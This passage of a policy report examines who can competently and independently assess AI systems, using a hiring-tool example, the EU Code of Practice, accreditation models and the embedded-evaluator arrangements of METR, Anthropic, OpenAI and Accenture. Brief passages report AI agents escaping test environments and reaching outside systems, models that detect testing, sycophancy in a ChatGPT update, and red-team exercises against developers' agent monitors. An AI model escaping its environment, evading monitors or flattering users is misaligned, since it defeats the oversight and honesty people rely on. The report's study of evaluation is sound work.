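| Product settings, scores and faults | Vendor | Trade secrets; contracts with customers |
| Who got an interview or a job | Hospital group | Applicants' privacy; fear of discrimination claims |
| What a rejection cost someone | Applicants | They may not know that software screened them |

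The developer may be able to see the text of each request, but Pratt and Tanjaya note that privacy rules and contracts can prevent companies from passing such data along the chain. The hospital group also cannot compare how the tool treats men and women, or disabled and non-disabled applicants, unless somebody records each applicant's sex and disability status. Removing that information from the data gives applicants some privacy but makes discrimination harder to find.

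Trade secrecy is a different obstacle because it protects the company, not the applicant. A vendor that publishes its faults may help its competitors and give evidence to people who want to sue it, so the most honest company could look the most dangerous. Pratt and Tanjaya think governments may have to require disclosure where commercial incentives discourage it, and the summary of their report recommends that policymakers plan national monitoring of AI after release.

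Companies can share much without publishing individual records. Pratt and Tanjaya recommend that they release totals to the public and give trusted outside researchers access to more detailed data, under contracts and with technical privacy protections. For example, the vendor could report rejection rates across all its customers for applicants with and without career breaks, without naming an applicant or an employer. It would have to withhold figures for very small groups because someone might recognise a single person in them, but faults are also hardest to detect in those groups.

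All of this works less well for models that anyone can download. A developer that publishes its model's parameters receives no record of what people do with them, so it has to rely on surveys, outside researchers and reports from companies that choose to identify themselves. If the hiring vendor ran such a model on its own computers, the developer might never learn that the product existed.

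## What an assessor needs to know and be able to do

Even if the developer, the vendor and the hospital group pooled all their evidence about the hiring tool, someone would still have to interpret it. A lawyer might not notice that a test was too small to show anything, and an engineer might not know that a penalty for career breaks can amount to sex discrimination. An assessor is competent if they can reach a sound answer to a particular question about risk, but that competence does not automatically carry over to other questions. For example, someone who can tell whether a model helps with cyberattacks may be unable to tell whether it treats nurses fairly.

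### The parts of competence

An assessor needs technical skill in testing models. Much of this is elicitation, which means finding the instructions, tools and settings that bring out what a model can do, so that the results do not understate its abilities. In July 2026 an international network of government AI institutes finished its first best-practice guidance, which includes recommendations for external evaluators. According to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, the guidance covers how to choose tests that fit the question, keep settings and scoring comparable, and improve elicitation over repeated attempts.

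An assessor also needs to know some statistics to judge how much a test result shows. The hiring tool failed the four-fifths rule because it passed 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women. If those rates came from 40 men and 40 women, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 15-point gap would run from 6 percentage points in favour of women to 36 in favour of men, so chance could explain the gap. With 400 men and 400 women, the interval would be about 8 to 22 points in favour of men. Both tests produce the same ratio of 70 per cent, but the smaller one is much weaker evidence that the tool favours men.

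An assessor also needs expertise in the field where the harm could occur. To judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, an assessor has to know virology, since a wrong answer can be as fluent as a right one. Assessing a model's use in hiring requires knowledge of employment law and of how discrimination happens. If nobody has this expertise, or nobody consults those who do, the assessment can leave out a harm entirely. For example, New York City's audit law for hiring tools omits disability. Givens recalled, at a workshop summarised in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), that when advocates asked why, they were told disability discrimination would be too hard to measure. It is hard to measure by comparing selection rates, because disabilities vary and many applicants do not disclose them. A specialist might have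 suggested another method, such as checking how the tool scores a résumé that mentions a long illness.

The assessor must also know the setting in which the model will be used. In the hiring case, this means knowing how nurses describe their careers, what recruiters do with a ranking, and how often they overrule it. Without that knowledge, a tester may design a good experiment but use résumés unlike those nurses write.

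Access covers the model and records about it, such as its training history and earlier test results. By September 2026, several leading developers had promised to let outside evaluators into their operations. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful. An evaluator who can read a model's internal calculations but has no method for interpreting them learns very little about risk.

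How much computing an evaluator needs depends on the question. If an evaluator writes 500 résumés, makes one version of each with a career break and one without, and tries ten sets of instructions five times each, that makes 50,000 requests, which is manageable because each takes seconds. A test in which a model spends hours trying to break into a practice network uses far more computing per attempt, and the evaluator has to repeat it many times to find out how often the model succeeds.

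Finally, an assessor must be able to run tests without causing harm. In the summer of 2026, several models under test reached real outside systems, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, has since pointed to cases of AI agents escaping their environment, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Tests of biological knowledge pose a different risk, because a successful one produces instructions that the evaluator must keep secret. Even a test of the hiring tool could cause real applicants to be rejected if somebody ran it on the live system, or expose past applicants' personal data if the hospital group handed over old applications carelessly.

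### Seven candidates

The table compares seven kinds of possible assessor. The entries are judgements about a typical organisation or person of each kind, and some will do better or worse.

| Candidate | Testing skill | Field of harm | Setting of use | Access | Computing | Safe testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong: tests models daily | Mixed: employs some specialists | Weak: seldom sees the workplace | Strong: owns the model | Strong: runs its own data centres or rents them | Mixed: has secure systems, but mistakes happen |
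| Specialist evaluator | Strong: its main work | Strong for a few risks | Weak: studies models more than workplaces | Mixed: the developer decides | Mixed: often relies on the developer | Mixed: depends on its security |
| Government institute | Strong, where one exists | Strong on national security | Weak: knows few private workplaces | Mixed: by agreement or law | Mixed: depends on its budget | Strong: can use secure facilities |
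| Audit or consulting firm | Mixed: often new to models | Mixed: knows rules and records | Mixed: sees many clients | Mixed: sees the client's files, seldom the developer's | Weak: rarely needed it before | Mixed: used to secrets, not to dangerous tests |
| Academic | Strong: invents many of the tests | Strong: universities cover most fields | Mixed: depends on fieldwork | Weak: usually the public version | Weak: small grants | Mixed: ethics boards, few secure laboratories |
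| Deployer | Weak: has other work to do | Mixed: knows its own trade | Strong: works there | Weak: sees only the product | Weak, but needs little | Mixed: can try a tool without acting on it |
| Affected people | Weak, without training | Mixed: know the harm at first hand | Strong: know what reaches them | Weak: may not see even a score | Weak | Weak: may suffer the harm they test for |

The developer is strongest on the technical parts of the assessment and weakest on the setting where the model is used. Roughly the reverse is true of the deployer and the affected people, so none of them could replace the others, however hard they tried. A developer that hired employment lawyers could ask better questions about hiring in general, but it still would not know how one hospital group's recruiters use the scores.

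Large companies already draw on expertise from outside their testing teams. Westerhoff, whose team tests AI products at Microsoft, said at a workshop on third-party evaluation that her team works with colleagues across the company and with outside experts on particular harms. Appel, who wrote up the workshop, adds that in Westerhoff's experience, understanding a product well helps testers understand the harm it could do. This is a reason to include the vendor in an assessment, even though it has a stake in the result.

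Specialist evaluators are organisations whose main business is testing advanced models, such as the American nonprofit METR. Their knowledge is deep but narrow. A group that designs tests of hacking ability may have nobody who can judge medical advice. This is partly why the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, recommends that developers take in several evaluation organisations across the main areas of risk, each with deep expertise in its own. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with access close to an employee's. The letter also calls for evaluators to be free to publish their disagreements. Most of its signatories are unlikely to be neutral about how much work evaluators get, but the argument about expertise does not depend on their neutrality.

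Government institutes can consult officials who know how real attackers and weapons programmes work, which other assessors cannot easily do. They have much less reason to know about fields such as nursing. Audit firms are used to collecting records, interviewing staff and checking that a company did what it said it did, but they may have to hire people who can test a model.

Affected people can tell better than anyone else which errors matter, although they often appear in discussions of risk assessment as witnesses rather than assessors. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could neglect the harms that most affect people. A system staffed only by testing specialists would be prone to this, because they would concentrate on what they know how to test.

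### A combined assessment of the hiring tool

A complete assessment of the hiring tool would start with the hospital group and an employment lawyer deciding what it should ask. One question might be whether the tool is less likely to pass applicants with career breaks than equally qualified applicants without them, and whether the job's requirements justify any difference. They would have to define "equally qualified" in terms of registration, specialism and time on a ward.

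Nurses who have returned to work would then supply examples of how they describe their time away, and a specialist evaluator or an academic would use these to write pairs of résumés that differ only in the break. The vendor would supply a copy of the product with the hospital group's settings, along with a record of what the parser extracted from each résumé. The developer would identify the model version and keep it unchanged during the test.

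Suppose the tool passes 150 of 300 résumés without an employment break and 105 of the 300 matching ones with a break. The evaluator can establish that the break caused the difference, since nothing else varied within a pair. The evaluator might then find from the parser's records that two thirds of the additional rejections came from an error in how it handles missing dates, which the vendor can correct.

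The remaining third is harder to interpret. A nurse who has not practised for eight years may need retraining, so an employer can have a good reason to treat a long break as relevant. The evaluator has to rely on the hospital group's senior nurses to know how long a break has to be before skills suffer, and on the lawyer to know whether the law accepts that reason, because neither can be worked out from the statistics.

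An audit firm could check that the copy under test matched the product in use, and that the hospital group had supplied all of last year's applications from every department. A government institute would have the least to do here, though it might contribute through published methods. It would have a much larger role in assessing the same model's ability to help with a cyberattack.

Someone also has to combine the findings, and that person cannot be an expert in every subject they cover. Financial auditors face a similar problem when a client owns a mine and only a geologist can estimate what is in it. The APESB's *Exposure Draft 02/25* (2025) proposed adding international rules on using experts' work to the ethics code for Australian accountants. Those rules require an accountant to evaluate whether an outside expert is competent, capable and objective before using the expert's work, and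 prohibit using it if the expert is not. A lead assessor of the hiring tool could work the same way, without mastering each field, by asking what similar tests the evaluator has run and whether the conclusion goes further than the data.

### Qualifications under the EU Code of Practice

The EU has gone furthest in writing down what an evaluator of general-purpose models should know. Its voluntary Code of Practice sets out commitments that developers can follow to show they comply with the AI Act. One chapter covers systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models.

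Under that chapter, the teams that evaluate a model must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk in question. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists three alternative indicative qualifications: a relevant PhD or peer-reviewed work, experience in developing evaluation methods, or at least three years of relevant work or research. A biologist with a PhD who has never tested a model has one of these, as does an engineer who designed a widely used test but knows no biology. Together they would make a plausible team for biological risk, but two such biologists would not, because the team as a whole needs both kinds of expertise.

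An external evaluator must also have experience evaluating models, suitable information security and an agreement to protect commercial secrets. The Code does not require evaluators to pass an examination or hold a licence. The developer chooses the evaluator and explains in its report to the regulator how the evaluator is qualified. If the developer searches seriously, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody suitable, it may proceed without an external evaluator but must allow for the additional uncertainty.

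Part of what makes an evaluator competent in practice comes from the developer. The Code therefore also covers what evaluators receive:

- access to the model, where appropriate including its internal calculations and the version with the fewest safeguards
- information about the model, its training data and earlier test results
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most risks and methods
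- computing power, staff and engineering support

An excellent evaluator with three days and the public version of a model may produce worse evidence than an average one with a month and full access. Assessors also need engineering support, which is easy to overlook. If a software fault stops the model from using a tool during a test, its score falls and it looks safer than it is.

The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares eight American and Chinese developers against the Code's provisions on qualifications and access. But the provisions are loose enough that careful readers could disagree about whether an evaluator meets them. "Significant domain expertise", for example, could mean one senior virologist or a department of virologists.

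### The AI Office's scoring proposal

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, is developing a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. This would make that loose wording more precise. The Office has to judge whether developers comply with the Act, and the reliability of a developer's safety case depends on the evaluations behind it.

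In June 2026 the Office invited experts to apply for an online workshop. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) required applicants to have experience of high-quality evaluations of general-purpose models and their systemic risks, a good record of published work on governing those risks, or both. Evaluations could include attempts to misuse a model, studies of how much it helps a novice, and examinations of its internal workings. The Office selected 20 organisations, and experts from 19 took part on 15 July.

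The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* outlines two kinds of criteria that the Office presented at the workshop. Evaluators should be qualified, which means having expertise in the domain of the risk and the skills to evaluate models for it. They should also be independent, which means being free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The Office aims to disclose at least parts of the scoring system, which would let a developer estimate in advance whether its chosen evaluator would be acceptable.

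Participants generally liked the proposal but had questions and concerns. They suggested clarifying how the scoring would work and commented on the criteria for financial and management independence. The Office replied during the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October 2026. It presents those replies as its current views, which may change as the field develops, so the proposal is not yet a settled rule.

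A minimum score on each criterion suits this work better than an average, because an evaluator skilled in testing still needs to understand the harm it is testing for. Suppose, for illustration, that the Office rated evaluators of biological risk from 0 to 5 on testing skill, biology, information security and independence. One evaluator scores 5, 1, 5 and 5, and another scores 3, 4, 3 and 4. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.5, even though it knows too little biology to tell whether a model's laboratory instructions would work. If the Office instead required at least 3 on every criterion, the first would fail and the second would pass.

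A minimum would also exclude some useful specialists. A university biology department with no experience of testing models would fail on its own but could strengthen a team. The Office could address this by scoring the team that will do a particular evaluation instead of the organisation that employs it. Scoring teams would also help when staff leave, since a small evaluator may lose most of its knowledge of a subject when one person changes jobs. However, the Office would have to score far more often.

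The choice of participants probably affected the discussion too. Organisations that evaluate general-purpose models know the work best, but the Office would also score them, so they have an interest in criteria they can meet. An organisation that was expert in employment discrimination but had never evaluated such a model would have had trouble getting into the workshop. This was reasonable for a workshop on systemic risk, but it makes the result less useful in other fields. The proposed scores would not help the hospital group decide whom to hire to test its screening tool.

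### How the EU chooses its scientific panel

The scoring proposal also leaves out the experts who advise the regulator. The AI Act provides for a scientific panel that can warn the AI Office about a model through a "qualified alert", which lets the Commission use its powers to request information from the developer. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* adds that panel members may evaluate models themselves. Panel members are individuals, not organisations, and the Commission appoints them, whereas developers choose the external evaluators they hire.

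The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) sets out the selection rules for a panel of 60 members, who serve renewable 24-month terms. Each member needs a PhD in a relevant area or equivalent experience, as well as professional experience and a proven scientific impact on AI or the study of its effects. Members may not work for or have a contract with any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, and must declare other interests.

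Candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight areas, including model evaluation, risk assessment methods, cyberattacks, the developer's own security, and measuring the computation used in training. One broad area covers misuse and deployment, including biological weapons, manipulation, public health and discrimination. The Commission could therefore fill that area without appointing anyone who knows about hiring.

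At least four fifths of the panel's members, or 48, should be nationals of the EU or of Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway. Each of those 30 countries should have between one and three members, if it has suitable candidates and the panel can still cover the necessary subjects. In principle, half the seats could each go to a country's only qualified applicant, even if better-qualified applicants from elsewhere missed out. But the panel is also more likely to include people who know how national authorities and industries work. Qualified candidates who do not get a seat go on a reserve list, from which the Commission can replace members who leave.

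Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel and Nicolas Moës is its vice-chair, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Its members first met in person on 23 November 2026, at their second regular meeting, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. They have other jobs, and the Commission pays them only for particular tasks that the AI Office requests. Sixty part-time experts can spot a weak argument in a developer's report, but they are a poor substitute for a laboratory that runs tests every day.

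### How accreditation works elsewhere

Many industries rely on accreditation to establish that an assessor is competent. A recognised body examines an organisation and attests that it can carry out particular tests or inspections. This differs from certifying a product. For example, a laboratory accredited to measure lead in drinking water has shown that it can do the test, but its accreditation is not evidence that any particular water supply is safe.

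Testing laboratories usually work to the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body sends assessors to watch the staff perform tests, inspect the instruments and check how the laboratory calculates its margin of error. Laboratories also take part in proficiency testing, in which an organiser sends the same sample to all of them and compares the results. If nine laboratories find between 9 and 11 micrograms of lead per litre and the tenth finds 16, the tenth has to explain the difference. Accreditation covers only named tests, so a laboratory accredited to test for lead cannot claim to be accredited to test for bacteria.

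Someone also has to check the accreditation bodies. In Europe they evaluate each other, and these peer evaluators need training. European Accreditation, the association of these bodies, describes a three-day workshop in Utrecht where staff from the Dutch, Finnish and Portuguese bodies trained new evaluators. An accreditation scheme for AI evaluators would also need people who understand model testing well enough to judge how others do it. Most people with that skill already work for developers, evaluators or government institutes.

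Financial audit focuses more on individuals. Auditors pass examinations, work under supervision and can lose their licence. It is easier to test auditors on their work because accounting standards define how a company should record a sale or a debt.

Sustainability reporting is a closer comparison, since the people who check companies' environmental claims include engineers and environmental scientists as well as accountants, and their methods are less mature. An exposure draft from SAICA, the South African accountants' institute, would adopt international ethics standards for these assessors, whatever their profession, that are meant to be equivalent to those for financial audits. This suggests that regulators can agree on how assessors should behave before they agree on every method of measurement. But good behaviour is only part of competence, because honest assessors can still use useless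 tests.

### Whether to accredit evaluators before the tests are settled

Laboratory accreditation works because a water sample contains a definite amount of lead, and chemists agree on how to measure it. Evaluations of general-purpose models had no comparable basis in November 2024, when Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) found that no standards existed to promote their quality or legitimacy. Three of the four requirements they proposed also appear in the Code of Practice: a result should reflect what happened in the test, hold outside it, and be reproducible by others.

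Methods have improved since then, though unevenly. Government institutes have agreed on much of what a good report contains. AISI lists a separate description of each evaluation, estimates of uncertainty and main findings that a non-specialist can follow. The network's 2026 guidance adds recommendations on running the tests but leaves some questions open. Agreement on how to report a test also does not establish that the test predicts harm. Models that can detect testing make this harder to establish, because a method that worked on earlier models may fail on newer ones.

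The main argument against early accreditation is that an accreditation body can only check an evaluator against some description of good practice. If the description is poor, accredited evaluators will repeat its mistakes with more authority, and a newcomer with a better method may fail the inspection. New York's yearly bias audits are a warning, because the law required employers to have them, and auditors were available to do them, before anyone had settled exactly what counted as the tool being audited.

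Waiting has risks too. Johnson (2026) reports in *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits, and lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. If the law creates demand for auditors before anyone can tell good ones from bad, companies will have reason to pick the cheapest. During the drafting of the Code of Practice, the European think tank interface argued that the AI Office should set up a clear accreditation scheme, and it wanted assessors whom developers would trust with information. That trust depends largely on information security, which an accreditation body could already check.

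Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations, but Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that its rules on conflicts of interest are full of loopholes. Even if that criticism is wrong, a standard that evaluators write for their own work is a weak substitute for inspection by someone else.

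Limited accreditation seems justified now. It would cover abilities that do not depend on any one AI test, such as keeping secrets, calculating uncertainty, preserving records and isolating a dangerous experiment. It could also cover the few tests whose methods are settled, such as counting how many men and women a hiring tool passes, although deciding which applicants are comparable still takes judgement. An evaluator accredited for that count should not be able to claim to be accredited to test a model for biological risk.

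Proficiency testing could check evaluators' competence even where methods are less settled, because it judges them by what they find and lets them choose their methods. An organiser could give each of five evaluators two copies of a hiring tool, one with a secretly added penalty for career breaks and one without. Without the second copy, an evaluator that reported bias in everything would get full marks. If only four of the five could tell the copies apart, that would suggest a weakness in the fifth's work, even if all five had used different tests.

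The method has limits. Planted faults may be easier to find than accidental ones, and evaluators may learn to look for the kinds that organisers tend to plant. To test evaluators on the gravest risks, the organiser would have to create a dangerous model on purpose and give it to several organisations, some of which might not keep it secure. The results would also go out of date at different speeds. Accreditation for counting selection rates could reasonably last several years, while accreditation for testing whether a model can evade human control might have to expire with each new generation of models.

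## What makes an assessor independent

An assessor is independent to the extent that the party under assessment, or anyone else with a stake in the result, cannot influence what the assessor examines, concludes or publishes. Even a competent assessor may have reasons to report what the developer wants to hear, such as the hope of another contract or a staff member's hope of a job with the developer. Independence does not make an assessment correct, but it makes a favourable one stronger evidence. For example, if a vendor could have blocked an unfavourable report on its hiring tool, a favourable report is weak evidence that the tool is fair.

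### The parts of independence

An assessor can be independent in some respects but not others. The table shows what could go wrong in each respect if the vendor commissions an outside audit of the hiring tool.

| Part | Question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Does either party own or govern the other? | The vendor's parent company owns the audit firm |
| Funding | Who pays, and does payment depend on the findings? | The vendor pays the last instalment only for a clean report |
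| Appointment | Who chooses the assessor and can replace it? | The vendor picks the firm with the most lenient reputation |
| Scope | Who decides what to examine? | The vendor leaves career breaks out of the contract |
| Access | Who decides what the assessor sees? | The vendor shows the ranking but not the parser |
| Editorial control | Who decides what to publish? | The vendor deletes the page on missing dates |
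| Future employment | Where may the assessor's staff work next? | The lead auditor has applied for a job with the vendor |

A vendor that controls the appointment of its auditors can distort the result even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a model has a serious fault, and each of three auditors has an 80 per cent chance of finding it, independently of the others. If the vendor hires all three in private and publishes only the most favourable report, the public learns of the fault only if all three find it. The chance of that is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent, so the vendor can publish a clean report almost half the time. If it had to name one auditor in advance and publish the result, it could publish a clean report only 20 per cent of the time.

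Assessors often describe their work as first-, second- or third-party. In a first-party assessment, an organisation assesses itself, as when the vendor tests its own tool. In a second-party assessment, a customer or someone else with an interest in the product assesses it, as when the hospital group tries the tool before buying it. A third party is separate from both the supplier and the customer, but the vendor may still have chosen and paid it, so the label alone doesn't establish independence. The Center for Democracy and Technology uses "third-party AI assessment" for everything from audits of simple systems to government approval before release and evaluators embedded in a developer. Two assessments with the same label can therefore differ in most rows of the table.

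Access is the hardest part of independence to get right, because the developer being assessed usually grants it. A journalist can test a public chatbot without depending on the developer, but sees only what any customer sees. Evaluators who read the developer's internal records can learn far more, but the developer may withdraw that access if they displease it.

Assessors can gain a lot from access. METR's *Updates* lists two exercises in 2026 in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In both exercises, the evaluators found several new weaknesses that nobody could have found from outside. Developers also have legitimate reasons to restrict access. METR reported two security incidents at its own organization that year, although it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

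### Separation inside the developer

Much of the assessment of a general-purpose model takes place inside the developer, where nobody is independent of the company. A developer can still keep the people who assess a risk apart from the people who profit most directly from taking it. The EU Code of Practice deals with this in Commitment 8 of its chapter on systemic risk, which sets out four responsibilities:

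- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another suitable independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run activities such as research and product development manage the risks that those activities create, and respond to serious incidents.
- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work, including by conducting risk assessments. This executive must not also run the research or product development that creates the risk.
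- **Assurance:** someone such as the head of internal audit checks whether the whole process is adequate and reports to the board or other oversight body, with help from outside assessors where appropriate.

Suppose the head of products at the developer wants to release a new model. That executive is responsible for managing the risk. The chief risk officer's team tests the model and finds that it handles some dangerous requests worse than the last version did. Internal audit later checks whether the team ran every test the company had promised, and tells the board if the team skipped any. Under the Code, smaller companies can use a simpler arrangement, such as giving oversight to one board member. Under the Code, developers should also provide enough money and staff for these roles and protect people who raise concerns.

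This separation lets bad news bypass the person who least wants to hear it. A separate risk executive with direct access to the board might have taken the expert testers' doubts about OpenAI's sycophantic update to ChatGPT more seriously. But OpenAI lacked a test for sycophancy, and moving responsibility to a different executive would not by itself have supplied one.

Separation also can't remove an interest that the whole company shares. The chief risk officer and the head of products work for the same company and may both own its shares. A risk officer with €2 million in shares would lose €100,000 by recommending a delayed release that cut the company's value by 5 per cent. Board members also have duties to shareholders. Outsiders rarely see the internal argument, so they can't tell whether the risk officer approved a release or was overruled.

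### The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026

An embedded evaluator is supposed to know what an employee knows without being loyal to the company. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to taking in such evaluators and compared them with the regulatory supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, reported that the company had begun giving a team from METR access much like an employee's and that METR would publish its results.

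Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions of sensitive material. Its other evaluators get less access and have more limited rights to publish.

The loss of the veto was a real change from the older terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR under those terms, describes them. The reviewers saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have redacted any part of the review or stopped its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed no conclusions. That is mildly reassuring about this review but is little evidence of a veto's effect, because the public would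 not see a review that a company had blocked.

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Apollo is known for testing whether models deceive people, Transluce builds tools for understanding how AI systems behave, and Goodfire studies models' internal workings. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request publication delays.

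The agreed scope may matter as much as the redactions. An evaluator who has agreed to test a monitoring system may notice a problem in how the company trains its models but have no right to investigate it. OpenAI had earlier described its work with outside laboratories as open-ended testing, in which the laboratories apply their own methods to a particular capability. The evaluator then chooses the method, but whoever picks the capability has already decided much of what will be assessed. A delayed report can also be less useful, for example if the hospital group is warned about a model only after the vendor has built it into the hiring tool.

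### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best available test of what an evaluator with this much access can do. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. If models help build their successors, a developer may reach dangerous capabilities sooner than it expects and have less time to prepare safeguards.

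Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training computation, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, the units in which companies measure and charge for the use of language models. METR used most of them to analyse data.

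METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Much of the public evidence comes from an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of the index, scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent.

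Readers cannot check how METR weighed all this, because much of its evidence is missing from the published report. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it published a table listing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

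Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need in order to judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. METR also acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the conclusion depends partly on METR's judgement about material that hardly anyone else can see.

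Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. Details of how it speeds up research could help rivals do the same, which might be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's profits. But because the two interests coincide, an outsider cannot tell which one motivated a particular redaction. A right to redact "any non-public information" is also fairly broad, because almost everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public.

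Much of the public will know only the headline. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) attributed the finding to "an independent monitoring group". Readers who cannot see the evidence have to rely on the word "independent", so it matters whether the word accurately describes METR.

### Where METR disagreed with the company

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold by then, and that the company's August report had understated how much research had accelerated.

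The dispute was over the wording of Anthropic's public report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the report acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version, which METR read, gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

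The public wording was defensible, since 1.97 is less than two and Anthropic suspected that the true figure was lower. But many readers would have thought the figure was well below two. Only someone with access to the private version could have corrected that impression. This is a good argument for giving evaluators privileged access, even if they can't publish everything they see.

The review is also some evidence that METR will criticise a company it depends on for access. In May, METR (2026) had already written that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Among other problems, the report cited a staff survey whose sample size and questions made it weak evidence about overall risk. Anthropic gave METR closer access later in the year despite this criticism.

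The headline finding, that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast, is weaker evidence of independence. It might worry a regulator but please an investor, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. However, METR does not seem to have been hoping to confirm it, since Mowshowitz observes that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that METR is not, because it is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. As evidence of the closeness, Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from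 the audit.

METR later criticised Anthropic, which shows that such ties do not always silence an evaluator. They may still influence one, because a friendly evaluator might criticise a company's wording while giving it the benefit of the doubt on larger questions. The objection about revocable access is harder to answer. A bank supervisor's authority comes from law, so a bank cannot end the supervision because it dislikes a report. Anthropic granted METR's access voluntarily, so Amodei's comparison with banking makes the present arrangement look more independent than it is.

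### The AEF-1 standard and the open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, is an attempt by evaluators to settle some of these questions themselves. Under the standard, the developer must not exercise organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest. Evaluators also fill in a checklist, where they state, among other things, whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the developer or one of its direct competitors. METR, Transluce and SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, were among the first to use the standard.

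The conditions thus combine prohibitions, which prevent conflicts of interest, with disclosures, which leave readers to decide how much a conflict matters. Disclosure is reasonable if readers can also see the evidence. If the evidence is redacted, they may learn that an evaluator had a conflict but be unable to check whether it affected the result.

The AI Evaluator Forum published its open letter on embedded evaluators on 18 September 2026. Besides wanting evaluators from several organisations, the signatories ask for conditions that correspond closely to the parts of independence:

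- Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make payment depend on its findings.
- The evaluator should have full editorial control, subject only to time-limited redactions that protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- It should be able to speak directly to the developer's board and publish the terms on which it works.
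- It should have protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue if it criticises the developer.
- Its access should match that of senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

Direct contact with the board would let the evaluator reach the people responsible for oversight under Commitment 8 without going through the executives who run research and products. The signatories describe embedded evaluation as a complement to wider public transparency and access for other researchers.

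On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with each company expecting to invest at least $1 billion over five years. This arrangement does not meet the letter's first condition. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of its programming tool, Claude Code. Because Accenture is also a customer, its work looks partly like a second-party assessment.

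A large customer may be well placed to demand answers, and it has its own reasons for wanting a safe product. But it may also be reluctant to publicise a fault in something its staff rely on. Anthropic states that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but the managers responsible for this contract may still worry about losing it.

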